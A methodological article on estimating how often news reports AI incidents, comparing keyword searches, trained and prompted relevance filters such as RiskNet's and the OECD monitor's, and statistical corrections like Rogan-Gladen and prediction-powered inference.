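Many of the hazards are statements that something bad might happen. AIM's entries include a forecast by Goldman Sachs that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, a warning about AI from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service (MI6), and Tesla's plan for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. RiskNet's annotators would probably have called the first two risk discussions and might have called the third irrelevant. AIM's daily yield of 25 therefore includes both incidents and some of the discussion about risk, which AIM selects by a rule that RiskNet doesn't use.

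### Negative impacts in a fifth of AI articles

*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* implies a much milder ratio of one article in 5.2, since 19.1% of its AI articles described a negative impact. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used Google News to collect articles from 266 news sites in 30 countries, covering January 2020 to June 2023. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, summarise the AI system in each article and any negative impacts the article associated with it. The model produced 37,689 pairs of systems and impacts from 17,590 of the 91,930 articles.

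They wanted a broad supply of examples to help developers anticipate what a new AI system might do to people, not to count incidents, so a harm that a critic fears was as useful as one that has occurred. The impacts fall into ten categories, among them economic impacts, privacy and AI governance. An article predicting that translators will lose their work describes a negative impact in this sense, but no incident. The right comparison for the 19.1% is therefore RiskNet's share of articles on AI risk, which is 17% in Common Crawl News and 30% in the sample.

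Even that comparison is rough. Most of the period precedes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the articles describe different products and worries. The sample also depends on which articles Google returned, and the 19.1% depends on what GPT-3.5 Turbo classified as a negative impact.

### Why the ratios aren't interchangeable

The table lists these results together. Neither the OECD's monitor nor the Google News collection has a recall figure, so the last column gives 1 ÷ P, the highest possible overcount ratio.

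| Collection | Target | Unit | Share kept | Examined per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, labelled sample | Any AI risk | Articles | 30% | 3.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, labelled sample | Incident reports | Articles | 9.65% | 10.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Common Crawl News | Any AI risk | Articles | 17% | 5.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Common Crawl News | Incident reports | Articles | 3.5% | 29 |
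| *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* | Negative impacts | Articles | 19.1% | 5.2 |
| OECD | Incidents and hazards | Events | About 2.5% | About 40 |

AIM counts events rather than articles, so its having the highest number doesn't show that its starting pool is the noisiest. A heavily covered incident counts once, as does a product launch that two trade magazines picked up. If the average AI event attracted four articles and the average incident or hazard attracted eight, the 1,000 events would contain 4,000 articles, and the 25 that AIM keeps would account for 200 of them, or 5%. The same day's news would then give a ratio of 40 for events and 20 for articles. If incidents attracted fewer articles than other AI news, the ratio for articles would be above 40.

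The pools of articles also differ before filtering, because RiskNet matches only an article's top keywords, AIM relies on its news supplier's tags, and Google uses its own criteria for what fits a query. A looser search returns more irrelevant articles, which worsens the ratio even if the news covers incidents just as often.

In one sample, using one definition, keyword searches overstate AI incidents by a factor of about ten. The factor is closer to 3 to 6 for all coverage of AI risk, and it may be 20 or more for incident reports in a raw archive.

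### Does a constant overcount leave the trend intact?

Most people look at keyword charts for the trend, and a keyword count can still show the trend correctly if it overstates coverage by the same factor every year. If the count is always ten times too high, a doubling of the count still means a doubling of incident reports, because a constant multiplier cancels out of any comparison between years.

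The overcount ratio is recall divided by precision, and precision depends on how much other AI news there is. Suppose journalists publish 1,000 incident reports in a year. A search with 95% recall selects 950 of them, along with 8,550 other articles about AI, so its count is 9,500 and its precision is 10%. The table shows four cases for the next year, with the same search and recall.

| Second year | True incident reports | Other articles selected | Keyword count | Change in count |
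|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double | 2,000 | 17,100 | 19,000 | +100% |
| Only other AI news doubles | 1,000 | 17,100 | 18,050 | +90% |
| Only incident reports double | 2,000 | 8,550 | 10,450 | +10% |
| Incident reports halve, other AI news doubles | 500 | 17,100 | 17,575 | +85% |

The defence works in the first row. In the second, the chart shows a 90% rise in "AI incidents", although the number of incident reports did not change. In the third, incident reports doubled, but the chart shows no notable rise. In the fourth, incident reports fell by half, yet the chart looks almost the same as in the second.

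These results follow from a general rule. As long as recall stays the same,

growth in the count = P × growth in incident reports + (1 − P) × growth in other selected articles

where P is the precision in the first year. The count's growth is a weighted average, and precision is the weight on the thing the researcher cares about. At 10% precision, incident reports have a tenth of the weight. At the 3.5% that Common Crawl News suggests, a doubling of incident reports would raise the count by 3.5%, which nobody would notice on a chart. A keyword count for AI is, to a close approximation, a measure of how much journalists write about AI.

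The weighting matters even more for short spikes. If a big product launch doubles other AI coverage for a week, a search with 10% precision will show a 90% jump unrelated to harm. The climate queries that Mahl and colleagues compared showed much the same pattern. Their curves were similar over five years but peaked in different months, and the worse query had a precision of 57%.

### Have incidents kept pace with AI news?

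The trend in a keyword count is still informative if incidents grow at about the same rate as the rest of AI coverage. AIM is the best source for checking whether they do, because the OECD tracks both the number of incidents and the number of AI events from which it picks them.

The absolute number of incidents is clearly rising. Stanford HAI describes a sharp increase in both AIM and the AIID. The AIID's annual total stayed below 100 until 2022, and it rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. On AIM's front page, the OECD writes that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news", though they seem to be getting more media attention. But in January 2026 the OECD's project team told a conference that the number of incidents per AI-related event was stable.

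A share can't be both stable and falling over the same period, so the two statements probably describe different periods or different series. The team could only have used data up to January 2026, and AI news may have grown faster than incidents since then. However, the front-page sentence is undated and had the same wording on 14 September, 22 October and 5 December, so the OECD could have written it long before the conference. The statements may also use different starting points, since a share that spikes and then returns to its old level has fallen since the spike but is stable over the longer run. The numerator may differ too, because the front page covers incidents and hazards together while the team spoke of incidents. If warnings about AI became a smaller part of the news and actual incidents didn't, both statements would be true.

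AIM's change of method complicates any comparison over several years. The OECD classified events with older machine-learning techniques until November 2024 and has used large language models since. It is reclassifying the earlier records with these models, but until it finishes, a sudden change in the share around November 2024 could come from the new classifier.

Neither statement supports the idea that incidents are taking up a growing share of AI news, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. On the OECD's evidence, most or all of the increase in reported incidents has come with an increase in reporting on AI generally. The increase may still be real, since more people use AI each year and both coverage and harm can be expected to grow with use. But a rising total is not evidence that AI systems are becoming more dangerous per use, or that journalists are becoming more interested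 in harm compared with other AI stories.

If incidents make up a stable share of AI news, the constant-error defence roughly holds, and a chart of AI articles greatly overstates the amount of incident coverage but shows about the right growth. If the share is falling, the chart overstates growth too. For example, if incident coverage rises by 50% while its share of AI news drops by a fifth, AI news must have grown by about 88% (1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875), and a keyword count would show growth close to that.

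Even if the share in AIM were perfectly stable, the precision of a keyword search could still fall. AIM's denominator consists of events that its supplier has tagged as concerning AI, whereas a keyword search also picks up articles about other subjects that mention AI in passing. Those articles could easily multiply as companies add AI to phones, cars and office software.

### Changes in the mix of incidents and sources

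So far this section has assumed that recall stays the same from year to year, but in practice it may change. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which is based on AIM, sorts incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some decline. A declining share doesn't have to mean fewer reports. If a theme goes from 100 of 1,000 entries to 150 of 2,000, its count grows by half while its share falls by a quarter.

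This shifting mix affects keyword counts because a search finds some types of incident more reliably than others. Reports about deepfakes nearly always use that word or mention AI, while reports about car crashes may not mention AI. If recall is 95% for deepfakes and 60% for crashes, and incident reports are split evenly between the two, overall recall is 77.5%. If deepfakes grow to 80% of the reports while the total stays the same, overall recall rises to 88%, and the search finds 14% more incident reports. Even a perfect relevance filter would leave this false increase in place, because it is applied only to articles the search found.

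Changes in the archive can produce a larger error than any of these. China News supplies two thirds of RiskNet's incident reports (177,000 of 264,700), and its coverage in the archive begins in October 2023. A monthly chart of all RiskNet reports would probably jump at that point, however many AI incidents occurred. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing countries or languages report which sources the counts come from, which also makes sense for comparisons over time. They also warn that an article's date may be that of an early report, a follow-up or a retrospective, so a rise in one month can reflect renewed interest in an old case.

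A researcher can check whether precision changes over time by labelling a fresh random sample of the selected articles from each year, but the samples need to be fairly large. With 200 articles a year and a true precision of 10%, the estimate for any one year will typically fall between 6% and 14%. At 95% recall, that corresponds to an overcount ratio between about 7 and 16, so two years with identical precision could appear to differ by a factor of two. Labelling 2,000 articles a year would narrow the precision range to between about 8.7% and 11.3%, but would take ten times as much reading.

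## How supervised relevance filters work and how accurate they are

A relevance filter selects articles by what they report, not just by the words they contain, so it can be much more precise than a keyword search. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues labelled, 9.65% of the AI articles were incident reports, compared with 90% of the articles that RiskNet's filter selected. The filter missed about a quarter of the incident reports in the sample.

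### Building a filter

A supervised relevance filter starts with a written rule for what counts as relevant, and that rule largely determines how many articles the filter keeps. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to check whether each article described any effect of an AI system on people, organisations or society, good or bad. GPT-4o kept 76% of 42,853 articles. RiskNet's rule for incident reports requires an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place, and its filter kept 3.5% of the AI-related articles in Common Crawl News. The two pools of articles differ, but most of the gap between the shares kept must come from the rules.

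People then apply the rule to a sample of articles. The sample should include hard negatives, meaning irrelevant articles that look relevant. A classifier for AI incidents learns more from a report on a carmaker's safety tests, which shares much of its vocabulary with a crash report, than from a cricket report. *Retrieving Floods without Floodlights* (Madureira, Madruga de Brito and Niekler, 2026) describes the same problem with irrelevant articles in German news about extreme weather. Searching for *Flut* (flood) also retrieved *Flutlicht* (floodlight), which a simple rule could remove, but one of the paper's classifiers still misclassified house and factory fires as wildfires.

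Researchers can train a classifier on the labelled articles. They usually start with a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. The model converts an article into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts those into a probability that the article is relevant. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the human labels.

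The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model the written rule and ask it to label each article. This needs no training examples, but it is still supervised in the sense that people write the rule and check the model's labels against their own. That check is needed to find out whether the model applies the rule as intended.

A trained classifier also needs a threshold, the probability above which an article counts as relevant. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) describes a classifier for headlines about large American companies. One in three headlines in its training set was relevant, compared with about one in eight in the full collection. A model trained on a higher share of relevant headlines accepts too many irrelevant ones, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.80, and the classifier kept 13% of the headlines. Raising a threshold usually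 improves precision but always risks lowering recall. A language model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, so the builder has to reword its instructions instead.

The last step is to test the classifier on articles it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues warn against putting reports of the same incident in both the training and test sets, because the classifier may then score well by recognising the incident.

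A filter's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers draw the test sample. *NewsRECON* (2026), a system that matches images to news articles, used a small language model to discard more than 75% of a news collection as irrelevant. The researchers checked 25 accepted and 25 rejected articles and agreed with the model on 41 of the 50, or 82%. But 5 of the 25 rejected articles were relevant. At those rates, out of every 1,000 articles, the filter would accept 250, of which 210 are relevant, and reject 750, of which 150 are relevant. Its recall would be 210 out of 360, or 58%. The 82% agreement rate does not measure this share of relevant articles that the filter keeps. The recall estimate is very rough because it rests on only 25 rejected articles.

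### AIM's classifier before November 2024

The OECD's incident monitor, AIM, originally used a trained classifier that worked on single sentences. The OECD's *Event Registry data* illustrates the method with a sentence about a Tesla Model S that, with Autopilot on, crashed into a parked car and killed Naibel Leon. Software first finds the named entities, such as Tesla, Autopilot and Naibel Leon. It then marks two of them, for example Autopilot and Leon, and the RoBERTa model estimates the probability that the sentence describes an AI incident involving that pair.

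This replaces a vague question about an article with a precise one about a sentence, and it doesn't require the term "AI". But it can miss reports that don't put the system and the harm in the same sentence, such as one that describes a crash in its first paragraph and doesn't mention Autopilot until its sixth.

Event Registry, AIM's news supplier, trained the model on 766 positive examples and 996 hard negatives, then tested it on 245 positives and 94 hard negatives. Precision was 89% and recall 90%. But 72% of the test examples were incidents, so a program that called every example an incident would have scored 72% for precision and 100% for recall. The published figures imply that the model wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 negatives, or 29%. It should wrongly accept a smaller share of ordinary sentences, which are easier to reject, but incidents are also far rarer in ordinary news,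 so its precision in use may have been well below 89%.

A second model, which sorted the incidents by harm, did worse. It scored 76% for the level of harm and 57% for the type, such as physical, financial or reputational. It was trained on the same 766 positive examples, spread over seven types, and its input was only the sentence in question and the next two. Charts of AIM's older data by type of harm are therefore much less reliable than the totals.

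The older method also used a broader definition. It covered unexpected events that led to potential harm or to "deviations from expected performance", and it treated even a simple statistical credit score as AI. When the OECD changed its method in November 2024, it changed both the model and what it counted.

### One article's path through AIM today

AIM now relies on language models that apply the OECD definitions. For example, the models would apply them to a city newspaper's report that a driverless taxi had hit a cyclist and broken her arm.

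1. Event Registry groups the article with other coverage of the crash into one event and tags it with concepts. AIM retrieves the event because "self-driving car" is one of the AI-related tags.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of the event. It discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and keeps this one.
3. GPT-4o, a larger model, reads the same summary and classifies the event as an incident.
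4. The models repeat the process on the full text of each article. The newspaper's report counts as an incident. Suppose there are two other articles, one about a councillor who wants the taxis suspended and one about whether the technology is ready, and that the models classify both as hazards.
5. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so AIM records the crash as a hazard.

The OECD gives an example in which an event is labelled a hazard because two of its articles are classified as hazards and only one as an incident. This vote among articles guards against misleading summaries, since an event is dropped if none of its articles qualifies. But it also means that an event in which someone was injured can be labelled a hazard because of commentary articles. This doesn't affect a combined count of incidents and hazards, but it could distort a count of incidents alone.

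An incident discarded at one step cannot be recovered later. If GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and the article check each kept 95% of true incidents, and their errors were independent, 86% would pass all three. The actual loss may be smaller because the models probably discard the same incidents by mistake, particularly when they read the same summary.

The OECD gives precision and recall for the old classifier but no accuracy figures for the current method. Accuracy is also a concern for other trackers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares a language model's ratings of incidents with expert consensus. One reason for the study was that such models sometimes invent details or give ratings that cluster in a narrow part of the scale.

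### How accurate RiskNet's filter is

RiskNet's keyword step passes AI-related articles to a language model, which in one pass decides whether each article describes an AI risk and, if so, extracts details such as the system, actor, harm, time and place. RiskNet classifies articles with enough of these details as incident reports and the other risk articles as risk discussions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the results with human labels on 2,000 articles. They published precision and recall for each class, from which the number of articles in each cell follows:

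| Class | Human labels | Filter's labels | Both agree | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 193 | 163 | 147 | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| Risk discussion | 407 | 493 | 386 | 78.3% | 94.8% |
| Irrelevant | 1,400 | 1,344 | 1,327 | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Any AI risk | 600 | 656 | 583 | 88.9% | 97.2% |

The last row combines incident reports and discussions. Zhang and colleagues report 95.5% precision and 97.2% recall for identifying AI risk. The table gives the same recall but a precision of 88.9%, since 583 of the 656 articles the filter flagged as risk were actually about risk. The published "precision" is probably overall accuracy, mislabeled, because the filter sorted 1,910 of the 2,000 articles correctly into risk and non-risk, which is exactly 95.5%. Accuracy is higher than precision here because it also counts the many irrelevant articles that the filter correctly rejected.

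Articles about AI risk are easier to find than incident reports because they only have to be about the right topic. An article about the dangers of deepfakes mentions them repeatedly, so the model has many chances to detect the topic. An incident report has to meet several conditions at once. If the model found each of four required details 93% of the time, independently, it would find all four in only 75% of reports, which is close to its actual recall.

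The errors in the sample fit this explanation. The filter missed 46 incident reports, and the totals in the table imply that it labelled at least 34 of those as risk discussions. In those cases it identified the subject but too little evidence of an event. Such errors do not affect a count of all AI risk coverage, but they remove reports from a count of incidents. Zhang and colleagues accepted this loss because they wanted reliable details for matching reports of the same incident.

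### What a keyword step makes unrecoverable

A language model that filters the results of a keyword search can't recover articles the search missed. RiskNet's keyword step found 95.6% of the articles from two incident collections. If that rate also holds for news in general, the two steps together find about 93% of articles on AI risk (0.956 × 0.972) and 73% of incident reports (0.956 × 0.762). Even a perfect language model would raise both figures only to 95.6%.

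Event Registry's tags similarly limit what AIM can find. If Event Registry had tagged the taxi crash only as a road accident, GPT-4o would not have received the coverage to classify.

Builders accept this loss mainly because of cost. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) paid about €230 to have GPT-4o sort 29,000 news texts by topic. At that price, sorting all 674 million articles in RiskNet's largest source would cost more than €5 million, while sorting only the 2.30 million that passed the keyword step would cost about €18,000.

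Kuzman and Ljubešić also trained a much smaller model on 15,000 of GPT-4o's labels, and it came within one percentage point of GPT-4o's score. A model like this could replace the keyword search and read every article. But if all its training examples had passed a keyword search, it might simply learn that relevant articles contain the keywords.

### Trained classifiers against prompted language models

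A few hundred labelled articles can be enough for a small classifier to beat a large language model. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched American news for "mpox" and "monkeypox", then compared ways of picking out the articles mainly about the 2022 outbreak. They measured each method's agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

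| Method | Kappa |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.95 |
| BERT, trained | 0.91 |
| Naive Bayes, trained | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 0.80 |

Naive Bayes scored slightly higher than Claude even though it ignores word order. Kunjar and colleagues explain that the task was easy to solve from words alone, since an article that uses the word "monkeypox" five times is probably about monkeypox. The trained models were also tested on fewer articles (150 or 200 instead of 500), so small differences in the table mean little.

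The order changed on a task that required more interpretation, which was to identify how an article framed the outbreak, for example as a failure of public health agencies. Claude scored 0.63, DeBERTa 0.45 and Naive Bayes 0.28. Recognising an AI incident probably falls between these tasks. It requires more than counting words, but the rule is based on facts and doesn't require interpreting the journalist's angle.

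The German study of extreme weather is a closer parallel because the articles had to report an actual flood or storm, not just discuss the danger. Madureira and colleagues trained a classifier on 350 articles for each of seven hazards and gave an open language model, Ministral 14B, much the same instructions as the human annotators. They also took a majority vote of these two and a topic model, which groups articles by the words they share.

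| Method | Precision | Recall | Articles selected per 100 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search and simple rules | 35.0% | 100% (assumed) | 286 |
| Trained classifier | 64.7% | 85.3% | 132 |
| Prompted language model | 58.3% | 97.6% | 167 |
| Majority vote | 70.1% | 89.0% | 127 |

The trained and prompted models had almost the same F1, a score that combines precision and recall (0.736 and 0.730). But they would give quite different counts, because the prompted model accepted more articles, both relevant and irrelevant. All the recall figures also leave out relevant articles that the keyword search missed.

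Accuracy varied widely between hazards. The best method for landslides reached an F1 of 0.93, while the best for heatwaves reached 0.59, although each test had only 100 articles. A filter for AI incidents could likewise be accurate on average but poor for one type of harm. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which reviewers checked an automatic classifier of security incidents and found that only 13% of the incidents in its worst category belonged there. They checked precision only for security incidents, so the classifier's accuracy on the AI harms in the same collection is unknown.

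Other comparisons also favour trained models over prompted ones when the labels follow a specific convention. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) tested models on assigning articles to seven newspaper desks, using outlets absent from the training data. A trained French model assigned 79.9% of articles correctly, compared with 75.3% to 77.8% for three prompted language models, and adding examples to the prompt didn't help. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that trained models beat most prompted ones at identifying topic and genre, but not at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

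In RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues tested the language model Qwen3-14B on describing AI incidents rather than finding them. They compared its accuracy with instructions alone and after training on labelled incidents. Training raised its accuracy from 65% to 80% in identifying whether an AI system or a person caused the incident, but only from 51% to 54% in rating the overall level of risk.

Training a classifier seems the better choice when a project has a stable rule and people to label a few hundred articles. That may change, because most of the prompted models in these studies were small, Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Prompted models are also easier to change. If the OECD revises its definition of an incident, it can edit the instructions in an afternoon, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels.

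### When the human labels disagree

All these scores depend on the human labels being correct, but people often disagree about them. Two annotators for Madureira and colleagues independently labelled 100 articles and agreed on 77. Given how often each label occurred, about 51 agreements would be expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.53. They may have disagreed on an article that mentioned a man who travelled to his mother during "snow chaos", and on another that reported that low water in the Rhine had exposed a mine. Either could count as a mention of extreme weather, depending on how extreme the weather has to be.

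Discussion between coders can improve their agreement a lot. The two coders for Kunjar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.82 in the first round and 0.97 in the second. Some of the improvement must come from a clearer rule, but some may come from the two coders settling on shared habits that a third wouldn't adopt. Zhang and colleagues had a third annotator settle disagreements over incident reports, but they don't report how often that happened, which would have shown how easily annotators could tell an incident from a discussion.

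An accuracy score means less when people disagree about the correct labels. Kuzman and Ljubešić measured agreement on news topics with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. Two people scored 0.728 with each other, and GPT-4o scored 0.693 with one and 0.752 with the other. On that evidence, GPT-4o was about as good as another person, and not every difference between its labels and a person's should count as a model error.

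GPT-4o was also more consistent than one of the human annotators. When each labelled the same texts twice, GPT-4o scored 0.93 against itself and the annotator scored 0.80. Consistency is useful for tracking trends, but a model that always treated lawsuits as hazards would repeat the error in a second run, so comparing the two runs wouldn't reveal it.

### Models that change or disappear

The builders of a trained classifier can keep it and run it again, but a proprietary language model runs on its owner's computers, and the owner decides how long it stays available. According to OpenAI, a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through its standard API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left the API unchanged at the time. A later *Deprecation notice* listed audio and search versions of GPT-4o for shutdown in July.

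According to its published method, AIM uses GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If the OECD has to replace them, the new models may distinguish incidents from hazards differently, and the count could jump without any change in the news. The OECD can detect such a jump by running the old and new models on the same few months of articles before it switches. Once the old models are no longer available, that comparison is possible only if someone has saved their decisions.

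Saving a short justification for every label, as the tool described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* does, also helps people investigate mistakes later. A justification written by a language model may not be the real cause of its decision, but it at least shows a reviewer which part of the rule is in dispute.

Open models avoid much of the problem. Madureira and colleagues chose one they could run on their own computers, and Kuzman and Ljubešić published their trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues released their labelled test articles but didn't name the language model they used to identify incidents. Other researchers can therefore test a new filter on those articles but can't rerun the filter that produced RiskNet's counts.

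## Correcting a count for the filter's own mistakes

A filtered count is still an estimate, and RiskNet's is too low, unlike keyword counts, which are too high. When its filter flags 1,000 articles as incident reports, about 902 of them are, since its precision is 90.2%. But its recall is 76.2%, so the pool must contain about 1,184 incident reports (902 ÷ 0.762).

Multiplying a RiskNet count by 1.184 corrects it only where incident reports are as common as they were in the sample that Zhang and colleagues labelled.

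### Why precision doesn't carry over to another corpus

The sample contained 1,807 articles that were not incident reports, and the filter wrongly flagged 16 of them, a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. The table shows what happens if this rate and the recall stay the same while incident reports become rarer.

| Incident reports per 10,000 articles | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Filter's count | Precision |
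|---|---|---|---|---|
| 965 (the labelled sample) | 735 | 80 | 815 | 90% |
| 500 | 381 | 84 | 465 | 82% |
| 200 | 152 | 87 | 239 | 64% |
| 100 | 76 | 88 | 164 | 46% |

As prevalence falls, the number of correctly flagged articles falls in proportion, but the number of wrongly flagged articles hardly changes, because almost every article is irrelevant in all four cases. At a prevalence of 2%, precision is 64% and the count is 20% too high. At a prevalence of about 3.6%, the filter misses as many relevant articles as it wrongly flags irrelevant ones, so the count is correct.

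The filter's mistakes also distort trends. If incident reports fell by 79%, from 965 to 200 per 10,000 articles, the filter's count would fall by only 71%.

The same problem affects AIM's older classifier, which had a precision of 89% on a test set where 72% of the examples were incidents. The OECD's figures imply that it wrongly accepted 29% of the irrelevant examples. At that rate, its precision would fall to 7% if only one sentence in 40 described an incident, which is roughly the share of AI events that AIM now keeps. Ordinary sentences are easier to reject than those in the test, but the classifier could accept no more than 0.29% of irrelevant sentences, a hundredth of the test rate, if its precision were to stay at 89%. It may have achieved this, but a test on hard examples can't establish whether it did.

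### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with medical tests that miss some patients and misdiagnose some healthy people. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses recall and the false-positive rate instead of precision. Let t be the true share of incident reports, q the share that the filter flags, R its recall and F its false-positive rate. The flagged articles are the incident reports it finds plus the irrelevant articles it accepts:

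q = t × R + (1 − t) × F

Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

t = (q − F) ÷ (R − F)

In Common Crawl News, RiskNet's filter flagged 80,200 of 2.30 million AI-related articles, or 3.49%. The estimator puts the true share at about 3.46%, or 79,000 incident reports. The corrected count is close to the uncorrected one because the prevalence happens to be near 3.6%. Multiplying the flagged count by 1.184 would have given 95,000.

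The 95% interval runs from about 65,000 to 94,000. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) traces this kind of uncertainty to the estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, and to the main sample. The main sample here has 2.30 million articles, so it adds almost no uncertainty. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 16 false positives.

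The estimator becomes unreliable when R − F is small, because it divides by R − F. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested it on language models that guessed which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. For these models, R − F was between 0.14 and 0.46, and the average 90% interval covered at least three quarters of the range from 0 to 1. RiskNet's filter is much better, with an R − F of 0.75.

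The corrected estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a count. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. With the 29% false-positive rate from AIM's old test set, any flagged share under 29% would imply a negative number of incidents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which removes the impossible value but doesn't give a useful estimate. If a filter with poor recall flags nothing, no formula can recover what it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case in the monitoring of AI agents.

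The estimator therefore works better for rare events when it is applied only to documents that match the keywords. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched five million Texas police reports for crashes that involved a pregnant person. Keywords selected 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. They applied Rogan-Gladen only to the keyword matches, where most reports were relevant. Across all five million, where about one in 900 was relevant, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate would have shifted the total by about 5,000, nearly the number of actual cases. The same error would be even larger relative to the true count in a news archive with one incident report in 8,400 articles.

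### Labelling a sample of the same corpus

Researchers can avoid borrowing error rates if people label a random sample of the corpus they want to count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine such a sample with machine labels for everything else. For a simple share, the estimate is:

filter's share in the whole corpus + (people's share in the sample − filter's share in the sample)

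The term in brackets is the filter's average error with the sign reversed. A random sample lets us estimate that error on this corpus without knowing its cause.

Suppose researchers draw 2,000 articles at random from the 2.30 million in Common Crawl News. People identify 84 of them (4.2%) as incident reports, and the filter flags 68 (3.4%), including 54 of those 84. The filter's recall would then be 64%, the same as the share of articles from the AIID and AIAAIC that it accepted. Because the filter's share of the sample is 0.8 percentage points too low, the researchers add 0.8 points to the 3.49% it flagged in the whole corpus. The corrected share is 4.29%, or about 99,000 incident reports.

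A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), gives the machine labels a weight that depends on how good they are:

people's share in the sample + weight × (filter's share in the whole corpus − filter's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the filter. The best weight in this example is 0.78.

| Method | Estimated incident reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's count, uncorrected | 80,200 | – |
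| Rogan-Gladen, RiskNet's published error rates | 79,000 | 65,000–94,000 |
| Hand-labelled sample alone | 97,000 | 76,000–117,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from the new sample | 100,000 | 79,000–121,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 99,000 | 84,000–114,000 |
| PPI++ | 98,000 | 84,000–113,000 |

If the new sample looked like this, the borrowed error rates would have made the estimate about a fifth too low, and its interval would have excluded the better estimates. With the new labels, Rogan-Gladen gives about the right level but is no more precise than using those labels without the filter. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the machine labels are perfect. Here, PPI++ is about as precise as labelling 4,000 articles without using a filter.

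Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to samples in which some articles have a higher chance of selection than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give every article a corrected label. For an article that nobody has read, this is simply a model's prediction. For one that people have labelled, it is:

prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

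Suppose an article had a 1 in 100 chance of being selected for a person to read, the filter predicted 0, and the reader finds that it is an incident report. Its corrected label is 100, because it stands for about 100 similar articles, most of them unread. The average of the corrected labels over the whole corpus is an unbiased estimate of the share of articles that are incident reports.

Egami and colleagues tested this correction with 100 human labels per dataset. In one set of 500 texts, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, but the share of misinformation estimated from its raw labels was off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed that bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction still removed the bias, but its typical error was 4.9 points,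 compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. Using the inaccurate model therefore didn't make the corrected estimate worse, but it saved very little labeling work.

These guarantees hold only if researchers choose which articles to label at random, with a known, nonzero probability for each article, rather than picking ones that look interesting. Researchers also shouldn't use the same labels to train a filter and correct it, because the filter will look too accurate on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Egami and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the labels into groups and correcting each group with a model trained on the others. Every method here also treats the human labels as correct, which is doubtful where careful coders disagree.

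### When error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen correction works on a new corpus only if the filter's recall and false-positive rate are the same there. Reusing the old precision instead requires that a flagged article be as likely to be relevant as before. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that which assumption is more plausible depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If the label comes first and shapes the text, relevant articles should look much the same however common they are, as should irrelevant ones, so recall and the false-positive rate should be stable. News fits this fairly well, since an incident happens and then a journalist describes it.

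Wu and Resnick also simulated the effect of choosing the wrong assumption. With a weak classifier, assuming that scores kept their meaning gave an estimate of 24% when the true share was 60%. In another simulation, assuming that each class still looked the same gave 98% when the true share was 33%. A better filter gives some protection against a wrong assumption. With a strong classifier, the estimates were 53% and 63% when the true share was about 60% in both cases.

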